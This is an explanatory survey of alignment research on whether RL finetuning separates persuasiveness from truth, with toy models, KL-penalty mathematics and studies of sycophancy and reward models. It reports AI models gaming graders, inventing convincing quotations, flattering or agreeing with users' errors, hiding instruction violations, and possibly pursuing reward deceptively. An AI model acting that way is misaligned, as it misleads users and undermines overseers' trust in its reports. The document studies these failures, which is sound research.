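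In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts are wrong. In its confession, the model then reports that the letter did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average probability that it broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher. If it broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

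The researchers also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The main answers got worse while their scores rose, as in the experiments with a lone judge. But the confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that would convince the grader. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls them a proof of concept.

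Confessions are more relevant to honesty than to truthfulness. Most missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake, and a model that believes a false claim does not know there is an error to confess. A confession also does not correct the answer, so a user who reads only the letter still sees the wrong word counts.

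## Why might RL finetuning break the link between persuasion and truth?

When nobody can easily check a model's answers, the reward has to depend on something people can judge, such as how convincing an answer is. Such a reward favors true answers only as long as more convincing answers are also more likely to be true. In December 2022, alignment researchers debated whether RL finetuning breaks that link while conditioning preserves it. A small mathematical model from the debate shows how this could happen, though the result depends heavily on its assumptions.

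### The argument in four steps

Buck Shlegeris wrote that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting or filtering for making a model useful, and that he had not heard a compelling argument that it was. The researcher davidad offered one in the comments.

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, people approve of an invented answer that looks well reasoned much more than they approve of "I don't know".
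2. In internet text, the features people judge by often accompany the features they care about. Writing that looks well reasoned is more likely to be coherent and to agree with other sources. A model trained to predict this text keeps some of these correlations.
3. RL finetuning rewards the features people judge by, which breaks the correlations.
4. Filtering finished outputs keeps the correlations, so an output that passes the filter is more likely to have the qualities people thought they were selecting for.

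Buck agreed that feedback is biased and that pretraining preserves useful correlations, but he was unsure whether RL and filtering differ in the way davidad claimed.

Suppose writers who give exact figures have usually looked them up. If a pretrained model imitates these writers well enough, its answers with exact figures will be more accurate on average than its other answers, so a filter that favours exact figures will improve accuracy. RL could instead teach the model to put exact figures in every answer, even when it has no basis for them, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to invent convincing quotations.

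But filtering can preserve a correlation between persuasiveness and truth only if it already exists in the model's own outputs. A model can write text that looks carefully researched without having done any research. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected the most persuasive of 12 replies from open models, accuracy fell slightly, so persuasiveness was already a poor guide to truth in those conversations.

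### Selecting a high score or causing one

Davidad called the danger of RLHF *causal Goodhart*, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which distinguishes between selecting cases where a measure is already high and intervening to make it high.

Selection always has a mild downside. If a score is the sum of quality and random noise, the highest-scoring answers score well partly because they are good and partly because of luck. They are still better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional Goodhart*.

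Selection can also fail through *extremal Goodhart*, where the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme values. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who had learned it near the ground would make bad predictions higher up.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who alters recorded grades raises them without teaching students anything. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two different tests, but a student's score on one then predicts their score on the other less well.

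*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. According to the paper, selecting answers by this reward would produce longer answers that are no better. But in the simplest case selection would still help, because an unchanged model's longer answers are more informative on average. Length stops being a useful sign of quality once the model learns to pad its answers.

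Filtering selects among a model's answers, while RL finetuning changes the weights that produce them. Erik Jenner, another commenter, suggested treating a model's internal computation as a chain of causes. If somewhat separate mechanisms make answers true and make them highly rated, RLHF could strengthen the second mechanism without strengthening the first. Jenner did not expect to find cleanly separable circuits, and he later became less sure of the argument after considering the effect of a KL penalty.

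### A model with three parts

Sam Marks, Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas turned this idea into a worked example. Their imaginary language model has three submodules.

- Submodule A tries to be both true and persuasive, and produces a quantity a.
- Submodule B tries to be true, with no effect on persuasiveness, and produces b.
- Submodule C tries to be persuasive, with no effect on truth, and produces c.

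The weights α, β and γ determine how much each submodule contributes to an output. None can be negative, and they must add up to 1. The output's truth score T and persuasiveness score P are

T = αa + βb

P = αa + γc.

These scores are on an arbitrary scale and are not percentages. Across outputs, a, b and c vary independently of one another. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with averages μA, μB and μC and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. The developer can measure P but wants T.

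Conditioning leaves the weights alone and selects outputs with a particular P. To find the average T of these outputs, we need to know how much of the variation in P comes from the part it shares with T. That part is αa, with variance α²σA². The total variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². Dividing the first by the second gives the amount by which T rises, on average, for each extra point of P:

slope = 1 / (1 + (γσC / ασA)²).

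The average truth score of outputs with persuasiveness p is therefore

E[T given P = p] = αμA + βμB + slope × (p − αμA − γμC).

The slope is positive whenever A contributes to the output and its contribution varies, so selecting more persuasive outputs also selects truer ones.

Marks and his co-authors assume that RL finetuning leaves the submodules largely unchanged and adjusts only their weights. The average persuasiveness is αμA + γμC. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training maximises this by giving all the weight to whichever of A and C has the higher average. The average truth score is then μA if the weight goes to A and 0 if it goes to C.

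For example, if all three weights start at 1/3, all three standard deviations are 1, and μA and μB are both 1, then the slope is 1/2. The table shows the results in this case for three values of μC, with conditioning set to match the persuasiveness that RL reaches.

| μC | Start | After RL | Conditioning at the same P | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | P = 0.5, T = 0.67 | P = 1, T = 1 | T = 0.92 | 7 |
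| 2 | P = 1, T = 0.67 | P = 2, T = 0 | T = 1.17 | 59 |
| 5 | P = 2, T = 0.67 | P = 5, T = 0 | T = 2.17 | 10 billion |

When μC is 2, RL doubles persuasiveness but reduces truthfulness to zero, while conditioning reaches the same persuasiveness and increases truthfulness. The standard deviation of P is 0.47, so P = 2 is 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and about 1 sample in 59 reaches it. When μC is 0.5, RL improves both scores and ends up slightly more truthful than conditioning.

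RL and conditioning differ because they respond to different properties of the submodules. RL puts all the weight on C if C is more persuasive than A on average. The slope for conditioning depends only on the weights and on how much each submodule's contribution varies between outputs. If C added the same large amount of persuasiveness to every output, RL would still give it all the weight, but conditioning could not select for it because no output would have more of it than another.

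Filtering the model's outputs after RL would not recover truthful ones. Once all the weight is on C, every output has a truth score of 0, so filtering has nothing better to select. A developer who wanted to rely on the original correlation would have to sample from the starting model.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that fits this example. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward in the starting model's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. With equal weights, the correlation between P and T is 0.5 for every value of μC. RL leads to reward hacking when μC is 2 or 5 but not when it is 0.5, so we can't tell from the starting correlation whether hacking will occur.

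Conditioning also requires many samples. Marks estimated that the number needed to match RL grows roughly as exp(μC²). At μC = 5, a developer would have to draw about 10 billion answers for each one delivered. In practice, developers often have to choose between a very persuasive RL-trained model and a less persuasive filtered one.

### Raising one score without the other

Jenner's example uses two positively correlated scores, X and Y, that follow normal distributions, and it doesn't rely on submodules. Here, X could be persuasiveness and Y truth, with a correlation of 0.6. The sample with the highest X out of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on X and about 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.9 above average on Y.

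A developer could instead change the distribution so that a typical sample has an X that high. The effect on Y then depends on how the distribution changes. Raising only the average of X does not increase Y, but raising both averages by 3.2 increases Y more than selection did. Jenner said he was unsure which kinds of change RLHF makes in practice.

If RL finetuning raises only average persuasiveness, the correlation between persuasiveness and truthfulness is still 0.6. The new model's more persuasive outputs still tend to be the truer ones, but its outputs overall are more persuasive than before without being truer. Measuring the correlation before and after finetuning would not reveal this problem, so researchers also have to compare average truthfulness.

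### How much the weight limit decides

Paul Christiano objected that the three-part model builds in a limit on what the language model can do. Because the weights must add up to 1, increasing C's weight means reducing A's or B's. Conditioning seems better because it can pick rare outputs that the adjusted model cannot produce regularly.

Suppose μC is 2 and each weight can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the others are. RL then no longer has to reduce truth to increase persuasiveness. It raises the weights on A and C to 1 and leaves β at 1/3, because B doesn't affect persuasiveness. Persuasiveness rises from 1 to 3 and truth from 0.67 to 1.33. Even if some other part of the training reduced β to 0, truth would still rise to 1. Conditioning at P = 3 would raise truth further, to 1.67, but only about 1 sample in 90,000 would qualify.

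Truth and persuasion plausibly compete to some extent, because an answer of fixed length has room for only so many caveats, sources and vivid stories. The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured is a trade-off of this kind. But nobody has shown that truth and persuasion compete for a fixed budget, and Marks said this was one of the assumptions that worried him most.

Marks thought another restriction mattered more for the comparison. In the toy model, RL can turn a submodule up or down but cannot improve it. Conditioning at P = 2 selects outputs in which A happened to do well, with an average a of 2.5 instead of 1, and C also did better than usual. If RL could train A to perform that well every time, it would make outputs more truthful as well as more persuasive. A real network may be flexible enough to learn this, though he doubted that it could exactly reproduce the distribution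 that conditioning selects.

How the submodules combine also matters. In the equations, every output blends all three. But Marks described capabilities as "competing for the steering wheel", and gave the example that a model can't imitate both a deceptive agent and an economist writing an excellent paper at the same time. That sounds more like a choice between alternatives than a blend.

Suppose half of a model's outputs imitate a careful researcher, with truth score 1 and average persuasiveness 1, and half imitate a salesperson, with truth score 0 and average persuasiveness 2. Persuasiveness varies within each half with a standard deviation of 1. Both RL and conditioning on high persuasiveness would favour the salesperson. Only 38% of the outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 would come from the researcher, and 8% of those with a persuasiveness of 4. Truth and persuasiveness are negatively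 correlated from the start in this example, so davidad's argument for filtering doesn't apply.

Buck objected more broadly that RL with a KL penalty should favour high-scoring outputs in much the same way as filtering does. Whether this holds depends on how the penalty works, which the next section covers.

### Strong filtering has its own extremes

The three-part model also makes conditioning look better than it is, because it uses unbounded normal distributions and so predicts that T will keep rising with P forever. Marks doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people observe in RLHF, because those failures also occur with best-of-n, which the example predicts should be safe.

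Limiting which outputs are possible is enough to change the result. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, as before, but no output can have X² + Y² above 16, then outputs with X = 2 have an average Y of 1.2, and those with X = 3 have an average of 1.6. The average falls to 1.4 at X = 3.5, 0.6 at X = 3.9, and 0 at the maximum of X = 4. Moderate filtering on X raises the average Y, but extreme filtering undoes the gain, even though X and Y are positively correlated overall.

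Davidad did not expect this to be a serious problem for language models, because he thought that some of the answers people approve of most would also be among the most useful. Jenner replied that the answers that look best may be the simplest ones, and that these may tend to be false. Even if some high-scoring answers are good, how often a filter returns them depends on how often the starting model writes them compared with bad answers that score equally well.

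Rohin Shah expected extremal Goodhart to be worse for conditioning than for RL. RL can change how a model produces answers so that its typical output scores highly, whereas conditioning has to search among increasingly strange outputs of the unchanged model. He also doubted that the two problems should be treated as mutually exclusive.

Who is right depends partly on how the errors in the score are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a score that equals true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are rare enough (a *light-tailed* distribution) and true value has no limit, raising the required score increases average true value without limit. If large errors are much more common (a *heavy-tailed* distribution) and large true values are rarer than large errors, an extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, so average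 true value falls back to its level before any filtering.

Heavy tails can also make optimisation harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

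Kwa and colleagues also tested reward models for heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues' guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of true value, and they acknowledge that this is probably not true in practice. For example, an argument for a false claim may be persuasive partly because it leaves out the inconvenient truth, and the guarantee would not cover that case.

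A modest reward threshold offers some protection even when the reward model makes a very large error. In an example from 2022 comments by the researcher LawrenceC, a million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, while one bad sentence scores 100,000 because of an error in the reward model. If all the sentences are equally likely, a filter that accepts anything above 99 returns the bad sentence about once in 10,000 times, whereas RL without a penalty would learn to write it every time. Stronger selection removes the protection. Best-of-n with a million draws would return the bad sentence about 63% of the time, and a threshold just above 100 would return only the bad sentence.

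LawrenceC also pointed to a theorem about sampling at random from the top fraction of outputs. Sampling from the top 1 in 59 makes any output at most 59 times as likely as it was originally, so an error found in 1 of every 10,000 outputs would appear in at most 59 of every 10,000 selected ones. When sampling from the top 1 in 10 billion, the guarantee is practically useless. In the three-part model, the bound is therefore useful when μC is 2 but not when it is 5.

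*take 13 rlhf bad conditioning good*, a follow-up to Buck's post, recommends asking for a high score that people still regularly reach. It acknowledges that conditioning also exploits human raters, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. Conditioning is therefore preferable mainly when a developer can accept a moderate score.

### Looking for separate mechanisms in real models

The three-part model describes a real language model only if the real model has a mechanism that makes answers more persuasive without making them truer. RL finetuning would also have to strengthen that mechanism more than the ones that make answers both more persuasive and truer, without otherwise changing these mechanisms much.

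Researchers have found some separable mechanisms for pleasing users. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied chat-trained models and compared correct agreement with a user, agreement with a false claim such as "18 − 12 = 5", and flattery. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each behaviour, they found an internal direction, as Du and colleagues did for truthfulness, and added it to the model's activity as it answered.

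Each behaviour changed with little effect on the other two. Flattery is the closest match for submodule C, because a model can praise a user whether its answer is true or false. Agreement with a false claim fits less well because it replaces the true answer. But praise may win approval without changing anyone's beliefs, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study how these mechanisms change during RL finetuning. Their results show that a mechanism for pleasing users can be separate from accuracy, but not that training would strengthen it.

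A controlled experiment on mathematics provides better evidence that RL favours some existing behaviours over others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on solutions in recognisably different formats, then used RL to reward correct answers. The models soon used one format almost exclusively. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in a format called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in one called TinyGSM. Early in RL, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, which was more accurate.

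RL did not always favour the more accurate format. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM was still more accurate. This time the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and its overall accuracy fell. The three-part model can't explain this, because in it RL always finds the weights with the highest average reward. RL also improved the accuracy of a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone, so it can refine a behaviour as well as choose between behaviours.

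RL can also favor different patterns of reasoning for different questions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned more than one pattern were trained with RL on a mixture of two types of problem. They learned to use the pattern that suited each problem, so how often they used each pattern depended on the mix of problems. A single set of weights on the patterns can't represent this. The model trained by Williams and colleagues also adapted to context, giving harmful encouragement only to users who rewarded it. A model trained for persuasion might likewise use accurate evidence where it works best and invent evidence elsewhere.

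Researchers also disagree about how much new ability RL creates. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. This view rests partly on tests in which the model from before RL often catches up with the RL-trained model if it gets many attempts per problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found instead that RL combined simple operations and short sequences of them into strategies the starting model did not already have. If RL can do the same with persuasion, measurements of the starting model's submodules would not predict the result.

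To test this directly, researchers would start with a model that has not yet been trained to persuade. They would look for internal directions that change how much its answers shift people's beliefs, and check whether strengthening each direction also changes the share of claims that are true. They would then train the model with RL to change beliefs and compare its answers with equally persuasive answers filtered from the starting model's output. They could follow the before-and-after comparison by Du and colleagues to check whether the original directions remained after training.

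Suppose RL training made the answers less truthful, and undoing the change along a persuasion-only direction removed most of the added persuasiveness and restored the lost truthfulness. That would be strong evidence for the mechanism Marks and Jenner had in mind. If undoing the change restored none of the truthfulness, the cause would more likely be the score or the starting model. If no direction from the starting model accounted for the added persuasiveness, RL would probably have created something new that the three-part model leaves out.

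## What changes when RL finetuning is kept close to the starting model?

In the three-part model, RL separated persuasion from truth because nothing limited how far it could move the weights. A KL penalty sets a limit. The mathematics supports Buck's view that RL then works much like filtering, provided training reaches the best possible balance of reward and penalty. It is less clear that real training reaches that balance.

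### The best balance of reward and penalty

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability the starting model gives to output x, q(x) the probability after finetuning, and r(x) the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

average reward under q − β × KL(q, p),

where KL(q, p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the finetuned model's outputs. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the weight of submodule B.

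To find the best q, define a target distribution

target(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log(target(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, p(x) cancels and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(q, target).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the target. The target is therefore the best possible result. It multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward.

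For the three invented answers to the Belphin question, the target looks like this.

| β | "An alien race", irrelevant quotation (score 0) | "Robots", plain reason (score 1) | "An alien race", apt-looking quotation (score 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| 1 | 9% | 15% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Reward as evidence

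The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates the prior probability of each possibility by multiplying it by how well that possibility fits new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If an answer's reward is three points higher than its rival's, its odds against that rival are multiplied by about 20 when β is 1, but by only 2.7 when β is 3.

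On this view, RL and filtering both approximate the same kind of updated distribution, RL by adjusting weights and filtering by discarding samples. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between a reward that defines the wrong distribution and training that fails to reach the distribution the reward defines.

A developer can choose the reward so that the update is exactly equivalent to conditioning. Suppose people think one answer has a 90% chance of being well supported and another has 30%. If the rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities and β is 1, the first answer's multiplier is three times the second's. The target is then the starting model's distribution conditioned on the answer being judged well supported.

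This way of choosing rewards comes from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that the finetuned model still predicts text, as the starting model did, but as if some condition held, such as that the text is helpful. They worry that RLHF could instead create an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. The hypothesis is about how a trained network works, so the formula for the optimum cannot establish it.

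Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. A pretrained model has to predict people who pursue goals, and RL might turn the mechanisms that make those predictions into a system that pursues goals itself. Even if the hypothesis is true, the developer may not know which condition the model has learned, because "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could both earn high reward. Similarly, a reward for convincing answers could select the writing of either careful experts or good salespeople.

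They point out that outputs become less varied after RL, which is another reason for doubt because the target distribution would keep every kind of equally good answer.

### Truth at a given score

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by a factor that depends only on the output's score. Like best-of-n and the score threshold, it therefore reweights outputs by score, and no method that only does this can change how truthful the outputs at a given score are.

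To prove this for a single prompt, let w(s) be the multiplier on the probability of each output with score s. Reweighting multiplies the total probability of true outputs with that score by w(s), and it does the same to the total for all outputs with that score. The true share is the first total divided by the second, so w(s) cancels. For example, suppose 10% of outputs have a score of 5 and 40% of those are true. Tripling their probability raises the true ones from 4% to 12% of all outputs and the false ones from 6% to 18%, so the true share is still 40%.

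The three methods differ only in the multiplier w. With a threshold, w is zero below the cut-off and constant above it. For best-of-n, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives w as n × U^(n−1), where U is the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher than the output being weighted.

All three methods make the average output truer if the starting model's higher-scoring outputs are truer at every level, and less true if those outputs are less true at every level, as with the careful researcher and the salesperson. A KL penalty only slows that decline. None of the three methods can cause the drop that RL caused in the three-part model, where the average truth score of outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 fell from 1.17 to zero.

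The result applies only to the score that training uses. If a reward model only approximates persuasiveness, reweighting by its scores can still change the truthfulness of answers that people find equally convincing.

Two reweighting methods can also reach the same average score but differ in truthfulness. In the Belphin example, best-of-2 has an average score of 1.47 and gives the true answer 39% of the time. The KL-penalised optimum reaches the same average at a β of about 2.7 but gives the true answer 28% of the time, because its exponential multiplier gives more weight to the top-scoring answer, which is false.

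### When more reward brings more truth

A simple rule gives the direction of change as the penalty weakens. In the target distribution, average truth is the sum of T(x) × p(x) × exp(r(x)/β), divided by Z, where T(x) is the truth score of output x. Differentiating with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of average truth = average of (T × r) − (average T) × (average r).

The right-hand side is the *covariance* of truth and reward, which is positive when truer outputs tend to have higher rewards. Its averages are over the current target distribution, not the starting model, so its sign can change as that distribution changes.

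In the Belphin example, the covariance between truthfulness and score changes sign as the penalty weakens. At first, the true answer scores 1 and the false ones average 0.86, so the covariance is slightly positive. As the penalty weakens, the apt-looking quotation displaces the irrelevant one, and the average score of the false answers rises. Truthfulness peaks at 30.1% and then falls. A positive correlation in the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that truthfulness will keep rising, because reweighting can move the outputs to a range of scores where the correlation is negative.

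Shapira and colleagues use this covariance to explain why RLHF can make models more sycophantic. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, the change under weak optimisation is approximately

(1/β) × share × (1 − share) × reward gap.

The share is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, and the gap is the average reward of answers that show it minus the average reward of those that don't. With a gap of 1 point and a β of 10, a model that agrees with users half the time would agree about 2.5 percentage points more often. A model that agrees 2% of the time would agree only 0.2 percentage points more often, so RL would do little to increase agreement in a model that rarely gives in to users.

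The gap comes from the comparisons that train the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward favours agreement overall only if the average log-odds that people prefer agreement to correction is positive. Suppose they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward favours correction overall, because raters' strong rejection of one falsehood outweighs their mild preference for the other nine.

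Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than correction. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and for each question a model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

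A model finetuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but the researchers measured this on all the questions together. The reward favoured correction on most of them, so the direction of the reward gaps alone doesn't explain the increase. Larger gaps on the minority of questions where the reward favoured sycophancy might explain it, or PPO might have done more than reweight the starting model's answers.

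Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that stops the optimum from becoming more sycophantic, which is a fixed deduction from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They did not test it in a training run. In the Belphin example, truthfulness falls from 30% to 15% at a β of 1. By the same calculation, deducting 0.86 points from each false answer would hold it at 30%. The deduction works because it gives different rewards to true and false answers that had the same original score. It requires a detector for false answers during training, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

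### The three-part example with a penalty

The three-part example shows how a penalty could limit the loss of truth. A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 1, 1 and 2. Unpenalised RL doubled persuasiveness to 2 but lowered truth to zero. Suppose a developer instead uses a reweighting method to reach the same average persuasiveness of 2.

| Method | Average P | Average T | KL divergence |
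|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.22 | 2 | 1.17 | 2.25 nats |
| Best-of-36 | 2 | 1.17 | 2.6 nats |
| Threshold at P = 1.81 | 2 | 1.17 | 3.1 nats |

Average T is the same in the last three rows because T rises by an average of half a point for each extra point of P at every level, so average T depends only on average P. The covariance rule gives the same answer. The covariance of T and P stays at 1/9 because the scores follow normal distributions, so increasing 1/β from 0 to 4.5 adds 4.5 × 1/9 = 0.5 to the starting average T of 0.67.

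The methods differ in how far they move the distribution. For a normally distributed score, the optimum's divergence is the squared increase in the average divided by twice the variance. P has a variance of 2/9, which gives 1 / (4/9) = 2.25 nats. The divergence for best-of-n follows from its multiplier and is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that no two outputs tie. With n = 36, this is 3.58 − 0.97 = 2.61. The threshold accepts about one sample in 23, so its divergence is log 23, or about 3.1. No method can reach the same average reward at a smaller divergence than the KL-penalised optimum, because that is what the optimum minimises.

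When μC is 5, the KL-penalised optimum that matches the persuasiveness of unpenalised RL is 20 nats from the starting model. RL would need the computation to get there only once, in training, whereas filtering would need 10 billion samples for every answer. LawrenceC commented that RL often finds sentences more than 30 nats from what the starting model would normally write, while a best-of-n search of that strength would take about 10 trillion samples. If RL could reach the optimum, it would therefore be as truthful as filtering at levels of persuasiveness where filtering needs too many samples to be practical.

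### Where the equivalence breaks down

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to represent the target. The three-part model can't represent it if RL can adjust only the three weights. With the averages above, average truth is always 1 minus C's weight. An average persuasiveness of 1.5 requires C's weight to be at least 0.5, so average truth can be at most 0.5, whatever the penalty. The target with the same average persuasiveness has an average truth of 0.92.

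Christiano wrote that RL with a KL penalty can produce this mismatch with conditioning only if the model's capabilities have such a limit. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because a large network can represent far more distributions than three adjustable weights can, though Marks suspected that even a large network cannot match the target exactly.

Training can also stop before the model reaches the target. The objective falls short of its maximum by β × KL(q, target), so with a weak penalty, a model can be far from the target while the objective is close to its maximum. Suppose a true answer and a false one have equal scores and equal starting probabilities. The target gives them equal probability. If the model writes only the false one, the objective falls short by β × log 2, which is 0.07 points of reward when β is 0.1. If training happens to drop the true answer early on,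 bringing it back therefore improves the objective very little.

After training, a finetuned model answers new prompts without a score and relies on what it learned from other prompts, whereas best-of-n scores the answers to each prompt. A habit that the reward justified in training, such as giving exact figures, may spread to answers where it has no basis. The formula describes the best response to each training prompt and does not cover how such habits carry over.

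The penalty also allows more movement on prompts where rewards vary more. If rewards follow a normal distribution and β is 1, the optimum raises the average reward by the variance, which is 4 points on a prompt where the standard deviation is 2 and 0.25 points where it is 0.5. The divergence is 2 nats on the first prompt and 0.125 on the second, while best-of-n produces the same divergence on both. Buck accepted that RL and best-of-n differ in this way, but saw no reason why either should be predictably worse.

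### Rare answers with huge scores

Even at the optimum, a single scoring error can undo the protection that a KL penalty provides. In LawrenceC's example, a million normal sentences score between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence scores 100,000 by mistake. Sampling only from sentences above a modest threshold would seldom produce the bad one. But he thought it would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, to find a KL penalty that improves the normal sentences without producing the bad one over and over.

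The formula shows that no β in this case lets the model learn much from the reward while avoiding the bad sentence. At a β of 20, the best normal sentence becomes 148 times as likely as the worst, but the bad sentence's multiplier is exp(5,000), so the model writes nothing else. At a β of about 7,240, the bad sentence still makes up half of all outputs. The penalty is then so strong that the best normal sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the model has learned almost nothing from the reward.

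This doesn't contradict the result about truth at each score, since the only sentence with a reward of 100,000 was bad from the start. The methods differ because an exponential function gives higher rewards larger multipliers, while a threshold gives everything above the cut-off the same one. Capping rewards at 100 solves the problem, since with a β of 20 the bad sentence then appears about 5 times in a million. More generally, if rewards run from 0 to R, the optimum can't make any output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was in the starting model.

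Kwa and colleagues prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the reward is heavy-tailed over the starting model's outputs, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the chance of a scoring error above t is 1/t², so that one output in a million has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to one in a thousand adds at least one point to the average reward, but the divergence is only 0.006 nats. The other 99.9% of outputs are no better than before. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a one-point gain requires a divergence of at least 0.5 nats, about 85 times as much.

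A small KL divergence therefore does not prove that the reward came from better answers. But if errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty has the same good effect as raising a filter's threshold.

Kwa and colleagues show that such distributions exist, but not that RL will find them. Real reward models may also lack the huge errors. When they searched for text that the Starling reward model overrates, the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the Llama chat model's ordinary output. Llama was very unlikely to write that text. Using it in 1% of answers would therefore add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it. A model can exploit mild, common errors, such as a general preference for confident answers, with a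 much smaller KL penalty.

### How close real training comes

Some evidence suggests that RL stays near the starting model even without a penalty for moving away. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised finetuning or GRPO, an RL method. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit KL term. At the same performance on the new task, the RL-trained models kept much more of their earlier abilities, measured on tests that included TruthfulQA. Models lost more of these abilities the further they had moved from the starting model, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

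When the reward is 0 or 1, conditioning the starting model on success gives the distribution that always succeeds while diverging least from the starting model. If the starting model succeeds a quarter of the time, the divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends towards such low-divergence solutions because it learns from the model's own outputs, while supervised finetuning pulls the model towards whatever examples the developer supplies.

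The experiments show only that RL moves a model less far from its starting point than supervised finetuning does, not that it moves the model as little as possible. In a small test with handwritten digits, the researchers calculated the perfect solution closest to the starting model and trained a network to imitate it. That network forgot less than the one trained with RL, so RL had probably not found the closest solution.

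RL finetuning can also break the link between persuasiveness and truth while keeping the model close to its starting point. In Jenner's example, where the two have a correlation of 0.6, the optimum raises persuasiveness by one standard deviation and truth by 0.6 standard deviations, at a divergence of 0.5 nats. Raising persuasiveness by the same amount without changing truth requires 0.78 nats. The penalty is smaller for the first change, but a developer who knew only that the divergence was below 1 nat could not tell which had happened.

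Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested whether sampling from the starting model can reproduce what RL does, without training or a reward. They sampled each text with probability proportional to the fourth power of its probability under that model. Their program repeatedly rewrites a text from a random point onwards and tends to keep the versions that the model gives a higher probability. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, this method nearly matched or outperformed the RL method GRPO.

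This supports the view that RL mostly *sharpens* a model, making its likely outputs even more likely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the result with a faster method. It found smaller gains on a model already trained with GRPO, as one would expect if RL had done part of the sharpening.

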